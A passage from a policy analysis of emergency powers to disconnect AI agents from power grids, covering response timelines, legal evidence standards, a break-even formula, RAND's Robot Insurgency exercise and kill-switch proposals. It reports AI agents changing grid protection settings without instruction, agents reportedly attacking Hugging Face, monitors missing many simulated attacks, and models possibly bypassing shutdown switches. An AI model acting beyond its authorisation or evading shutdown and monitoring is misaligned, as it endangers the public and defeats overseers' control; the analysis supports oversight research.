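The President could also lose the legal power to act during the delay. On this timeline, the President would sign the determination at 03:45. If engineers traced the failure to a faulty update at 03:00, they could rule out a malicious act before then.

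### Where saving time helps

While the failure is doubling every 30 minutes, each minute of delay increases its reach by about 2.3%, whichever part of the process causes the delay. Officials should therefore save time wherever it is easiest. But once the failure has reached all forty companies, saving a little time no longer prevents any spread.

If officials prepared a draft order in advance and saved 20 minutes, the minister's order would take effect at 03:05, with 22 companies affected instead of 36. The presidential order would take effect at 04:25, and all 40 companies would still be affected. The President and the Energy Secretary would have to save more than 75 minutes to spare even one company.

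Late detection can cancel out the operators' advantage. If nobody noticed the altered settings until 02:35, the operators would finish at 03:05, after the failure had reached 22 companies. Such a delay is plausible if the same agents process the alarms, as the unnoticed alarm failure in Ohio in 2003 suggests.

The results depend heavily on the doubling time, as the number of companies affected under each approach shows:

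| The failure doubles every | Operators finish at 02:35 | Minister's order takes effect at 03:25 | Presidential order takes effect at 04:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 11 | 36 | 40 |
| 60 minutes | 7 | 13 | 34 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 8 | 13 |

If the number doubled every ten minutes, people would be too slow under any of the three approaches, and only automatic disconnection could limit the spread. If it doubled every two hours, even the presidential order would spare 27 companies.

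The calculation cannot show that operators are faster than governments, because it uses times that assume they are. It also assumes that the failure spreads at a regular rate, which might not happen in a real failure. A faulty update could reach all forty companies at once, or the spread could slow as fewer healthy companies remained.

An affected company might not have a blackout either, because wrong protection settings may do no harm until a line develops a fault. Cutting the link at 04:45 could therefore still stop the agents from making the settings worse or undoing the engineers' repairs.

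A government order could also reach companies that had not acted on the warning. If 32 companies had cut their links by 02:35 and eight had missed the call or refused to act, a minister's order at 03:25 would be needed only for those eight. Officials would first have to find out which companies they were.

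## What evidence an order requires

Most emergency laws let an official order a disconnection before anyone has proved what is wrong, and most don't require an AI system to be responsible. Section 215A is an exception because it depends on malice, which investigators often take a long time to establish. A disconnection that causes little disruption can be worth ordering even if the chance of a real emergency is below 1%, but officials would struggle to persuade a court that such a small chance met the legal standard.

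### How early each standard allows action

Each law sets how close the danger must be and how sure the official must be. Under NC12, the failed British amendment, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise had already happened. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 sets a similar standard of belief but applies it to a threat, so it allows earlier action.

The table runs roughly from the standard that allows the earliest action to the one that allows the latest.

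| Wording | Power | How close must the danger be? | What must support the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "known or reasonably suspected" | CISA's emergency directives | A flaw that nobody has exploited is enough | A reasonable suspicion |
| "determines that an emergency exists" | Section 202(c), US | The harm can be some way off if the response can't wait | Evidence of a specific risk to supply |
| "reasonable grounds for believing" | Section 132, UK | A threat is enough | Evidence that would persuade a reasonable person that suspension is necessary |
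| "occurrence or imminent danger" | Section 215A, US | The malicious act and the disruption must be happening or about to happen | A written determination by the President |
| "satisfied" | UK emergency regulations; Australia's Part 3A | The event must have happened, be happening or be about to happen | A rational belief that every condition in the statute holds |
| "has occurred" | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The incident must already have happened | A determination after consulting two other officials |

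Under section 215A, the Energy Secretary's "judgment" applies to the choice of measures once the President has identified an emergency. The table omits the word because it does not govern when the Secretary may act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* quotes similar wording from section 202(c), which lets the Secretary order whatever "in its judgment will best meet the emergency". In both sections, whether an emergency exists is a separate question.

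Officials already use section 202(c) before any harm occurs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) announced an order to run extra power plants before a forecast hot spell.

Suppose the AI supplier in the test case discovers at midnight that a new update will make its agents change protection settings at 2 a.m. CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect immediately, because the flaw is a vulnerability. British ministers could argue that an emergency was about to occur. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an agent to misbehave.

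The U.S. House text of the bill mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only as something for CISA to consider when it decides what technical controls companies must have. The phrase does not let the Secretary issue an order sooner.

After 02:00 this difference mostly disappears, because the bill counts an unauthorised change to safety settings as an incident even without a blackout. A law that requires an incident to have occurred can still allow early action if it defines the incident by the AI system's behaviour rather than by the damage.

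### How far courts defer

The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling on the Campbell coal plant. At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that Congress had given the Secretary "sole discretion to determine how much risk is too much risk", S&P Global reported. The Department argued in its brief that the Secretary had "applied his expertise" to all the evidence, according to Utility Dive.

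The judges decided for themselves what "emergency" means instead of deferring to the Department, and then found its evidence legally insufficient. Benesch explains that the Department had predicted summer shortages without specifics about their "potential severity, timing, location, or likelihood". An official drafting an emergency order could check that it addresses all four.

An order must do more than copy the statute's language. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, another order for the Campbell plant, opens by finding an emergency due to "a sudden increase in demand or a shortage" and then lists several alternatives taken from the statute. A court will look mainly at the reasons that follow such a sentence. At 02:15 in the test case, an official could probably name the affected companies and describe what a faulty setting might do, but the likelihood of a blackout would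 be much harder to state.

In Britain, the leading case is *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), often called the Belmarsh case. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament had let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. To allow this, the government had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it could do only in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Eight of the nine judges declined to overturn the government's view that there was such an emergency. Lord Bingham called the question a "pre-eminently political judgment".

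The government still lost, by eight votes to one. Most of the judges could not see why the threat justified detaining foreign suspects while British suspects stayed free, or why the government would let the detainees leave for another country if they were so dangerous.

In Belmarsh, the British judges deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency but examined its response closely, so a British minister should take particular care to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The American judges examined the emergency itself, so an American official should take particular care to document the danger. Neither case involved a decision made within minutes, and the British judges were protecting personal liberty, which an order to disconnect software does not threaten.

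Even where a statute requires only that a minister be "satisfied" that the grounds for an order exist, British courts can check whether the facts the minister relied on existed and whether a reasonable minister could have drawn the same conclusion from them.

### Four factual questions

Engineers and officials can separately investigate whether something is failing, whether an AI system is the cause, whether the failure is spreading, and whether disconnection would stop it. The laws differ in which of these questions must be answered before an order is issued.

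| Power | Is something failing? | Is an AI system the cause? | Is it spreading? | Would disconnection stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215A | Yes, or about to | Not required, but there must be malice or another listed cause | Relevant to the effect on reliability | The Secretary judges what is necessary |
| UK emergency regulations | Yes, or about to | Not required | Relevant to how serious the damage is | The rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency |
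| Section 132 | A threat is enough | Not required | Not required | There must be reasonable grounds to think suspension necessary |
| Part 3A action direction | Yes, or about to | Not required | Relevant to the risk of serious harm | The direction must be reasonably necessary |
| CISA directive | A suspicion is enough | Not required | Not required | The order must aim to protect the system |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, and officials must know whose system it is | Not required | Not required, but the order must be proportionate |

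"Attribution" can mean identifying the system responsible for a failure, or identifying the person or government behind it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the first kind, because the Secretary has to address the order to the right company. Under section 215A, officials may not need a culprit's name, but they need grounds to think someone acted maliciously. The other laws in the table require neither.

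Identifying the system is still useful under every law, because otherwise nobody knows which link to cut. The attacker's identity matters more for later steps such as arrests, sanctions or a military response.

In the test case, one electricity company could answer two of the questions by cutting its link to the supplier, restoring the old protection settings and watching them for ten minutes. If the settings did not change, the agents had probably caused the earlier changes, and disconnection would probably work elsewhere. If the settings changed again, either the agents were running on the company's own computers or something else was changing them.

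### What happened in the Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how strongly attribution can influence officials even when the law does not require it. Smith and colleagues describe four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each, participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

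Each two-hour session had 11 to 14 participants. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 participants.

The scenario began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

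Before they learned the cause, participants found that the best response to one suspect could rule out the best response to another:

- If China was responsible, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly.

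Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a suspect data centre is a form of emergency disconnection, so participants thought at least some disconnections could go ahead before anyone had identified the attacker.

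Participants in every run doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems but did not know which those were, so they used the government's list of critical sectors, which is far too general for an engineer to work out what to disconnect. They were also unsure how much economic and social harm their own measures would do. Despite these gaps, fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

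The exercise is good evidence of what informed people ask for in a crisis, but weak evidence of what a real government would do. There were only four sessions, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between them. RAND's analysts also chose which points to report from the notes. No participant faced the consequences of a real shutdown, and the scenario's designers deliberately emphasised loss of control.

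Participants also received a definite answer about the cause halfway through, which real officials might not get within a week or at all. The exercise therefore can't show how long attribution would take, or how officials would behave if the experts kept disagreeing.

### The break-even probability

Officials who are unsure whether a failure is real can still estimate how likely it must be to justify disconnection. Let *p* be the chance that the failure is real and spreading, *C* the loss caused by disconnecting, *L* the loss if the failure continues, and *e* the chance that disconnecting prevents *L*.

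Waiting costs *p* × *L* on average. Disconnecting costs *C* whether or not the failure is real, and the loss may still happen if disconnection doesn't work, so the average cost is

*C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.

Disconnecting is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *e* × *L*. The break-even probability is therefore

*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*).

The official inquiry into the August 2003 blackout put its cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The calculation below assumes that an unchecked failure in the test case would cost $7 billion, the middle of that range, without adjusting for inflation. It compares three measures:

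- **Cutting the supplier's data links** costs $20 million. This is a guess of $500,000 for each of the forty companies, to cover extra staff and less efficient operation.
- **Cutting 1,500 MW of demand** costs $170 million. The inquiry thought Ohio needed a cut of at least this size in 2003, and the estimate assumes the same cost per megawatt as the blackout itself.
- **Blacking out half the region** costs $3.5 billion, which is simply half the assumed loss.

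| Measure | Break-even if *e* = 0.9 | If *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the data links | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Cut 1,500 MW | 2.7% | 4.9% | 24% |
| Black out half the region | 56% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

If cutting the data links had an even chance of success, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real and spreading failure exceeded about 1 in 175. Load shedding would leave the agents running, so its *e* might be only 0.1. To justify it, officials would need to believe that the chance of a real failure was at least 24%.

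Uncertainty about *e* matters more than uncertainty about the cost of a blackout. With *e* at 0.5, the break-even probability for cutting the links falls only from 1% to 0.4% between the inquiry's lowest and highest cost figures. But if the agents run on the companies' own computers, *e* could be close to zero, meaning that cutting the links would achieve almost nothing.

Delay also reduces *e*. In the illustrative timetable, where the failure doubles every 30 minutes, operators who finish at 02:35 spare 29 of the 40 companies. If *e* equals the share of companies spared, it is about 0.73 and the break-even probability is 0.4%. A minister's order that takes effect at 03:25 spares four companies, which raises the break-even probability to 2.9%.

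By this formula, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive was right to accept a shutdown over a "one percent chance" only if the shutdown could be expected to prevent a loss at least 100 times its cost.

No court has defined "reasonable grounds" or "imminent danger" as a percentage, but a 1-in-175 chance would be hard to describe as either. A minister could argue that even a small chance of a national blackout is a threat. The electricity companies can avoid this dispute because they need no legal grounds to cut their own links.

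### What the formula leaves out

The figures above include no deaths. US government departments value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new rules. Ten deaths caused by a disconnection would add about $130 million to *C*, far more than the assumed cost of cutting the data links. People disagree about whether officials should treat deaths as a cost like any other, especially when the people who die would have been safe without the order.

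An average also obscures how the harm is distributed. A power cut harms a household with a home ventilator far more than one without, and homes that share a circuit with a hospital may not lose power at all. A measure can pass the break-even test even if most of the harm falls on people who had no say in it.

The formula also compares disconnecting now only with never disconnecting, but officials could wait for better information. Suppose they would know for certain in another ten minutes whether the failure was real. If it was real, operators would finish at 02:45, with 14 companies affected instead of 11, and the delay would cost about $525 million. If the alarm was false, waiting would save $20 million. Waiting would therefore be cheaper on average if the chance of a real failure were below about 3.7%, whereas the simple formula's threshold for disconnecting is 0.4%. The case for waiting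 weakens if the new information might be wrong or late.

Repeated false alarms are another problem. If officials disconnected every time the chance of a real failure was 1%, about 99 of every 100 disconnections would be unnecessary. The policy could still be worthwhile financially, costing $2 billion in total to prevent an average of about $5 billion in losses. But after several false alarms, staff might respond more slowly and companies might question orders they would once have obeyed.

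### Who holds the evidence in the test case

No single organisation could answer all the factual questions at 02:05.

| Who | What they are likely to know | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Which customers' agents are changing settings, what the latest update did, and where the agents run | Cause, spread, and whether disconnection would work |
| Electricity companies | The old and new settings, and whether engineers can restore them | Whether something is failing, and whether disconnection works |
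| Reliability coordinator | The condition of the grid across many companies | How serious the failure is, and whether it is spreading |
| Government | Intelligence about possible attackers, and reports from other sectors | Whether there is malice, and whether other sectors are affected |

The government has the least direct evidence about the failing equipment. Participants in the RAND exercise likewise concluded that officials would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about an AI system's behaviour.

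The shortest relevant reporting deadline is in NERC's cyber incident standard, CIP-008-6. The standard covers a "malicious act or suspicious event", so a company can report strange behaviour without deciding whether anyone intended it. The company must report within an hour of determining that an incident has compromised or disrupted an important grid-control system. If a company made that determination at 02:15 and used the full hour, the failure would have reached 28 companies before the report arrived. The standard also doesn't bind the supplier, which may be the only company that can see what the agents are doing at all forty customers.

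Reports required by proposed laws on AI incidents would arrive too late to help that night. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill, would give developers seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has happened. Even the first notice under the British cyber bill could arrive a day after the event.

A more useful duty would require the supplier to warn every customer and the reliability coordinators within minutes of suspecting that its agents were changing settings without instructions. The draft bill's "reasonably believes" standard would be a sensible trigger, because the supplier would not have to find the cause first. The warning should name the affected companies and say whether cutting the link would stop the agents. Some warnings would be false alarms, but a phone call does much less harm than a disconnection, so much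 weaker evidence can justify it.

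## The case for deciding in advance, and the case against

An advance order is one that officials draft or authorise before an emergency, to take effect when stated conditions are met. In the mildest version, the order is already drafted but a minister still has to sign it. In the most drastic, a measurement triggers the disconnection without anyone's signature. The case for deciding in advance is good when the measure does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as cutting an AI supplier's data link. It is much weaker for blackouts, or for shutting down an AI model that millions of people use, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure whether an AI system is failing.

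### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI failures could spread faster than officials can deliberate.
2. Existing legal powers leave gaps.
3. Advance orders or automatic triggers would save the time that matters.
4. Wrongful disconnections would cost less than late ones.

Lawyers can largely check the second premise by reading statutes. The other three depend on facts that nobody has yet.

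Ordinary software and power grids already fail fast enough to make the first premise plausible. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Stockton (2018), in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, notes that most of the equipment failures in the August 2003 blackout came in the last 12 seconds of the cascade. But neither was an AI failure. The Hugging Face attack was one, and it went on for days, so officials would have had time to deliberate if anyone had told them about it. Nobody seems to have seen AI agents fail at one electricity company after another, so any estimate of how fast that would happen is a guess.

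The legal gaps described in the second premise exist, at least in the United States. Section 215A requires malice, CISA's directives don't bind private companies, and the AI Kill Switch Act is only a bill. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill's press release, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's two models. The main objection is that a gap in the government's powers matters only if the government has to act. An electricity company can cut its own link to a supplier without an order. The government is needed mainly for companies that refuse, can't be reached, or want legal protection first, and nobody knows how many there would be.

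Whether an advance order saves useful time depends on where the delay is. In the illustrative timetable for the test case, having a finished draft saved a minister 20 minutes and spared 14 of the 40 companies. A draft would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI took eight days to notice that anything serious was wrong. An automatic trigger could shorten a delay in noticing, but only if it detected the failure.

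The fourth premise is true of some measures but not others. By the break-even calculation, officials could tolerate many false alarms if each one only cut the data links, but very few if each one blacked out half the region. Even cutting the data links could become harmful if companies came to rely on their AI agents so heavily that staff could no longer run the grid without them. An automatic trigger might then itself cause a blackout by disconnecting the agents at all forty companies at once.

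### Pre-drafted grid orders

Paul Stockton, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wrote his study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory less than three years after Congress created section 215A. He argues that the start of an attack is the worst time to write an emergency order. He wants the Department of Energy and the electricity companies to draft "template" orders together, so that when an attack comes the Secretary can choose from orders they have already agreed on.

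A template has to be specific enough to act on. A company would learn nothing from an order to "protect and restore the reliability of the grid." But every company's network is different, so Stockton would leave the details to each company, which would write its own plan, train its staff and rehearse. Companies would also raise objections during the drafting, rather than asking the Department in the middle of an attack to reconsider. Congress provided no money for any of this work.

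Stockton sorts possible orders by how much they would disrupt normal service. "No-regrets" measures include calling in extra staff, postponing maintenance and holding more generation in reserve, which do little harm if an attack never comes. A "huge-regrets" order, at the other extreme, would split the grid into self-sufficient islands, which may not be technically possible.

An order to disconnect electricity companies from the internet falls in between, and is the closest to what the test case needs. It would stop an attacker from sending commands to hidden malware, but it would also disrupt wholesale power trading, email, and access to the websites where companies receive warnings. NERC's alert system, one of the Department's planned channels for emergency orders, runs on email, so a company that disconnected might not receive later orders sent that way. An order to cut only the AI supplier's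 link would avoid this problem.

Electricity companies have previously cut supply based on a forecast. In October 2012, as Superstorm Sandy approached New York, Consolidated Edison switched off part of lower Manhattan because seawater does far more damage to equipment that is carrying current. The company had warned customers hours earlier and planned to reconnect hospitals and pumping stations first. Stockton says the decision allowed a much faster recovery, but calls such shutdowns a "high-profile gamble".

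With templates, the President would still make the decision. Stockton suggests that a declaration should be "near-automatic" for attacks at the top of the federal government's severity scale, which pose an imminent threat to lives or to essential services over a wide area. He opposes publishing exact thresholds because an attacker could stay just below them or fake the warning signs to provoke a disruptive order.

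How well this would work depends on the trigger. Stockton considers solar storms the easiest emergency to plan for, because satellites measure them and no adversary is hiding preparations. He concedes that the effects of a cyberattack may be hard to predict until it is well under way. An AI failure is more like a cyberattack, because no instrument tracks the agents in the test case the way satellites track a solar storm, even if the agents aren't hiding anything.

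### Stock market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have gone further and halt trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount. After the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the official inquiry recommended planning trading halts in advance rather than relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

Under current US rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Computers check the index every second. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the four halts of March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 was spreading. All four were at the 7% level.

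| Date | Trading stopped at | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 09:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 09:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 09:30:01, one second after opening | Down 12% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. Chicago's futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. The staff were expecting the halt and already on the phone, so a minute is probably close to the fastest people can do this.

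The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were assessing their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the same four halts, is also positive on balance. It finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest.

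Economists disagree more about what happens before a halt. Traders who expect one may rush to sell while they can and so trigger it, which is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the trigger, and reports support for it in market data. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes the theoretical research on circuit breakers as mixed.

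China's experience was much worse. It introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016, and falling prices tripped it twice in the first week. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the mechanism and said its harm had outweighed its benefit, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts blamed trigger levels that were too low and too close together. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price changes and contributed to volatility.

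US exchanges also needed several attempts to set the right trigger levels for their circuit breakers. In October 1997 a fall of about 7% closed the market, which regulators later considered too small a fall to justify closing. The exchanges raised the thresholds, and in May 2010 the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without reaching the new 10% trigger. They then settled on the present levels. The exchanges had decades of price records to draw on, while anyone designing a trigger for AI failures would have almost no comparable data.

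A stock index is also far easier to measure than an AI failure. The test case is easier than most, because a company could keep a list of approved protection settings and automatically cut the supplier's link whenever an agent departed from it. That trigger would be nearly as clear as a 7% fall in the index, but it would miss an agent that left the settings alone and gave engineers false demand forecasts.

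### Companies' automatic shutdown plans

The Next Web (2026) reported that on 2 September 2026 OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The company plans graded responses to misbehaviour by its AI systems, with fully automatic shutdown reserved for severe cases. For now, its staff decide whether to shut a system down.

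A company needs no order or statute to stop its own systems. But the trigger is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on one AI system judging what another is doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios. OpenAI overhauled its response after studying that attack, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. Axios also describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

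Written thresholds don't solve the problem either, because people can disagree about whether one has been crossed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had crossed a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. The threshold refers to finding previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and one expert doubted that the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. A threshold such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500 avoids this kind of dispute because it can be measured directly.

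### The dispute over standing shutdown powers

ControlAI, which helped draft the failed British amendment, also supports the US bill. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, says the government must have the power to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security". The bill's sponsors add that no law requires developers to maintain a working way to stop their powerful models. They cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured such a requirement, but the institute campaigns for AI regulation and is not a neutral pollster.

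Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out the objections of Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The timings from past emergencies support his doubts about government orders. They don't count against the bill's other main requirement, that companies be able to shut down their models, because that ability would save time whoever made the decision.

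Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop trying to do better. This could happen, but OpenAI overhauled its monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, so competition on safety hadn't produced adequate monitoring either. He is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems, but an American electricity company can still cut its link to a Chinese supplier. That is a reason to address orders to the companies that use AI agents as well as to developers.

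The danger of political misuse is harder to answer. Thierer says a mandatory kill switch over any communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". People use AI models to look things up and to write, so suspending a popular model also restricts speech. A government that disliked a model's answers about an election could claim that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The bill's broad definition of loss of control might cover that claim, and the suspension order would have no expiry date.

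After the internet shutdowns and the Campbell coal plant orders, it would be naive to expect officials to use a power over AI sparingly.

The best reply is that officials without a suitable power will improvise, as they did with export controls in June 2026. A good statute could require them to give reasons, set a time limit and provide for review, which is a reason to tighten the present bill.

Opponents of the 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch worried that central control would create a single point of failure. A channel for shutting down AI systems would likewise attract hackers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) says that the bill would still rely on companies' cooperation, and that some models might eventually be able to bypass a switch.

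### The danger to hospitals

Hospitals have backup generators, but Stockton warns that emergency power systems fail when they run too long or when fuel deliveries stop. Hospitals also depend on other services that need electricity. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, a hospital in Austin lost the water pressure its heating relied on and had to move some patients.

Stockton objects to rotating blackouts in a severe attack because they treat every customer alike. He wants electricity companies to plan cuts by priority, so that major hospitals and water systems keep their supply for as long as possible. Engineers need to plan these cuts in advance because they can't easily separate a hospital from a shopping centre on the same circuit during an attack.

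Those who depend on an AI service are harder to identify. If the supplier in the test case built its agents on a large developer's model, hospitals might be using the same model to write up consultations or assign beds. Suspending the whole model would affect the hospitals as well as the supplier. As Anthropic found in June 2026, a company may be unable to cut off only some of its customers. An advance order should therefore name the accounts to suspend, and the developer should confirm beforehand that it can suspend those accounts alone.

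### Safeguards and the delay they add

Most safeguards apply before or after the emergency, so they need not slow the disconnection. The most likely exception is limiting the order to named companies, because officials could spend 10 or 20 minutes on the phone finding out who uses the faulty agents. They could avoid this by keeping a list of which companies use which supplier, but the list would need regular updates.

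Automatic expiry adds no delay, but it would be dangerous to copy the stock market, where trading can safely resume after 15 minutes. AI agents that came back on that soon might carry on changing settings. When an advance order expires, the legal obligation should end, but the agents should stay off until the company decides to restart them. India's 24-hour limit on orders by stand-in officials would be a sensible model, because it would force a minister to look at the case the next day.

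Reporting to legislators within a week also does not delay the emergency decision. The report should cover false alarms as well as real failures, since a trigger that is often wrong needs changing. Stockton's worry about attackers is a good reason to leave exact thresholds out of the published version, but it does not justify concealing that officials gave an order.

Court review adds no delay if the order stays in force during the review. The Campbell case shows that a slow review can be of little use to the company, but legislators can set a faster timetable, as California did for interruptions of phone service. A hearing within a few days would be realistic for an AI system.

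Compensation might save time, because a company that expects to recover its costs has less reason to argue. Officials might hesitate if the money came from their own budget, but it is useful for them to weigh what the order will cost other people. A legislature would have to decide whether to compensate only the company that receives the order or also its customers. Paying every customer of a popular AI model could cost far more than the $20 million assumed for cutting the data links in the test case.

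Legal protection for companies that obey in good faith should also save time, since their lawyers would have less to check. Australia's Part 3A already provides such protection. Stockton argues that companies ordered to cut off some customers need political support from the government as well as protection from lawsuits. But a protected company may carry out a bad order without questioning it. The protection should therefore exclude gross negligence, and a company should be free to query an order that would damage its equipment.

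Drills take time to run but should save time in an emergency. The systems that distribute US market data run circuit-breaker tests four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure, and later agreed on a common procedure. The electricity industry's security information centre has tested an emergency call with 1,208 people from 245 organisations.

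For the test case, an electricity company could switch off its AI agents for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with engineers standing by, and record what stopped working. That would give it a better estimate of the cost of a false alarm than the $500,000 per company assumed here.
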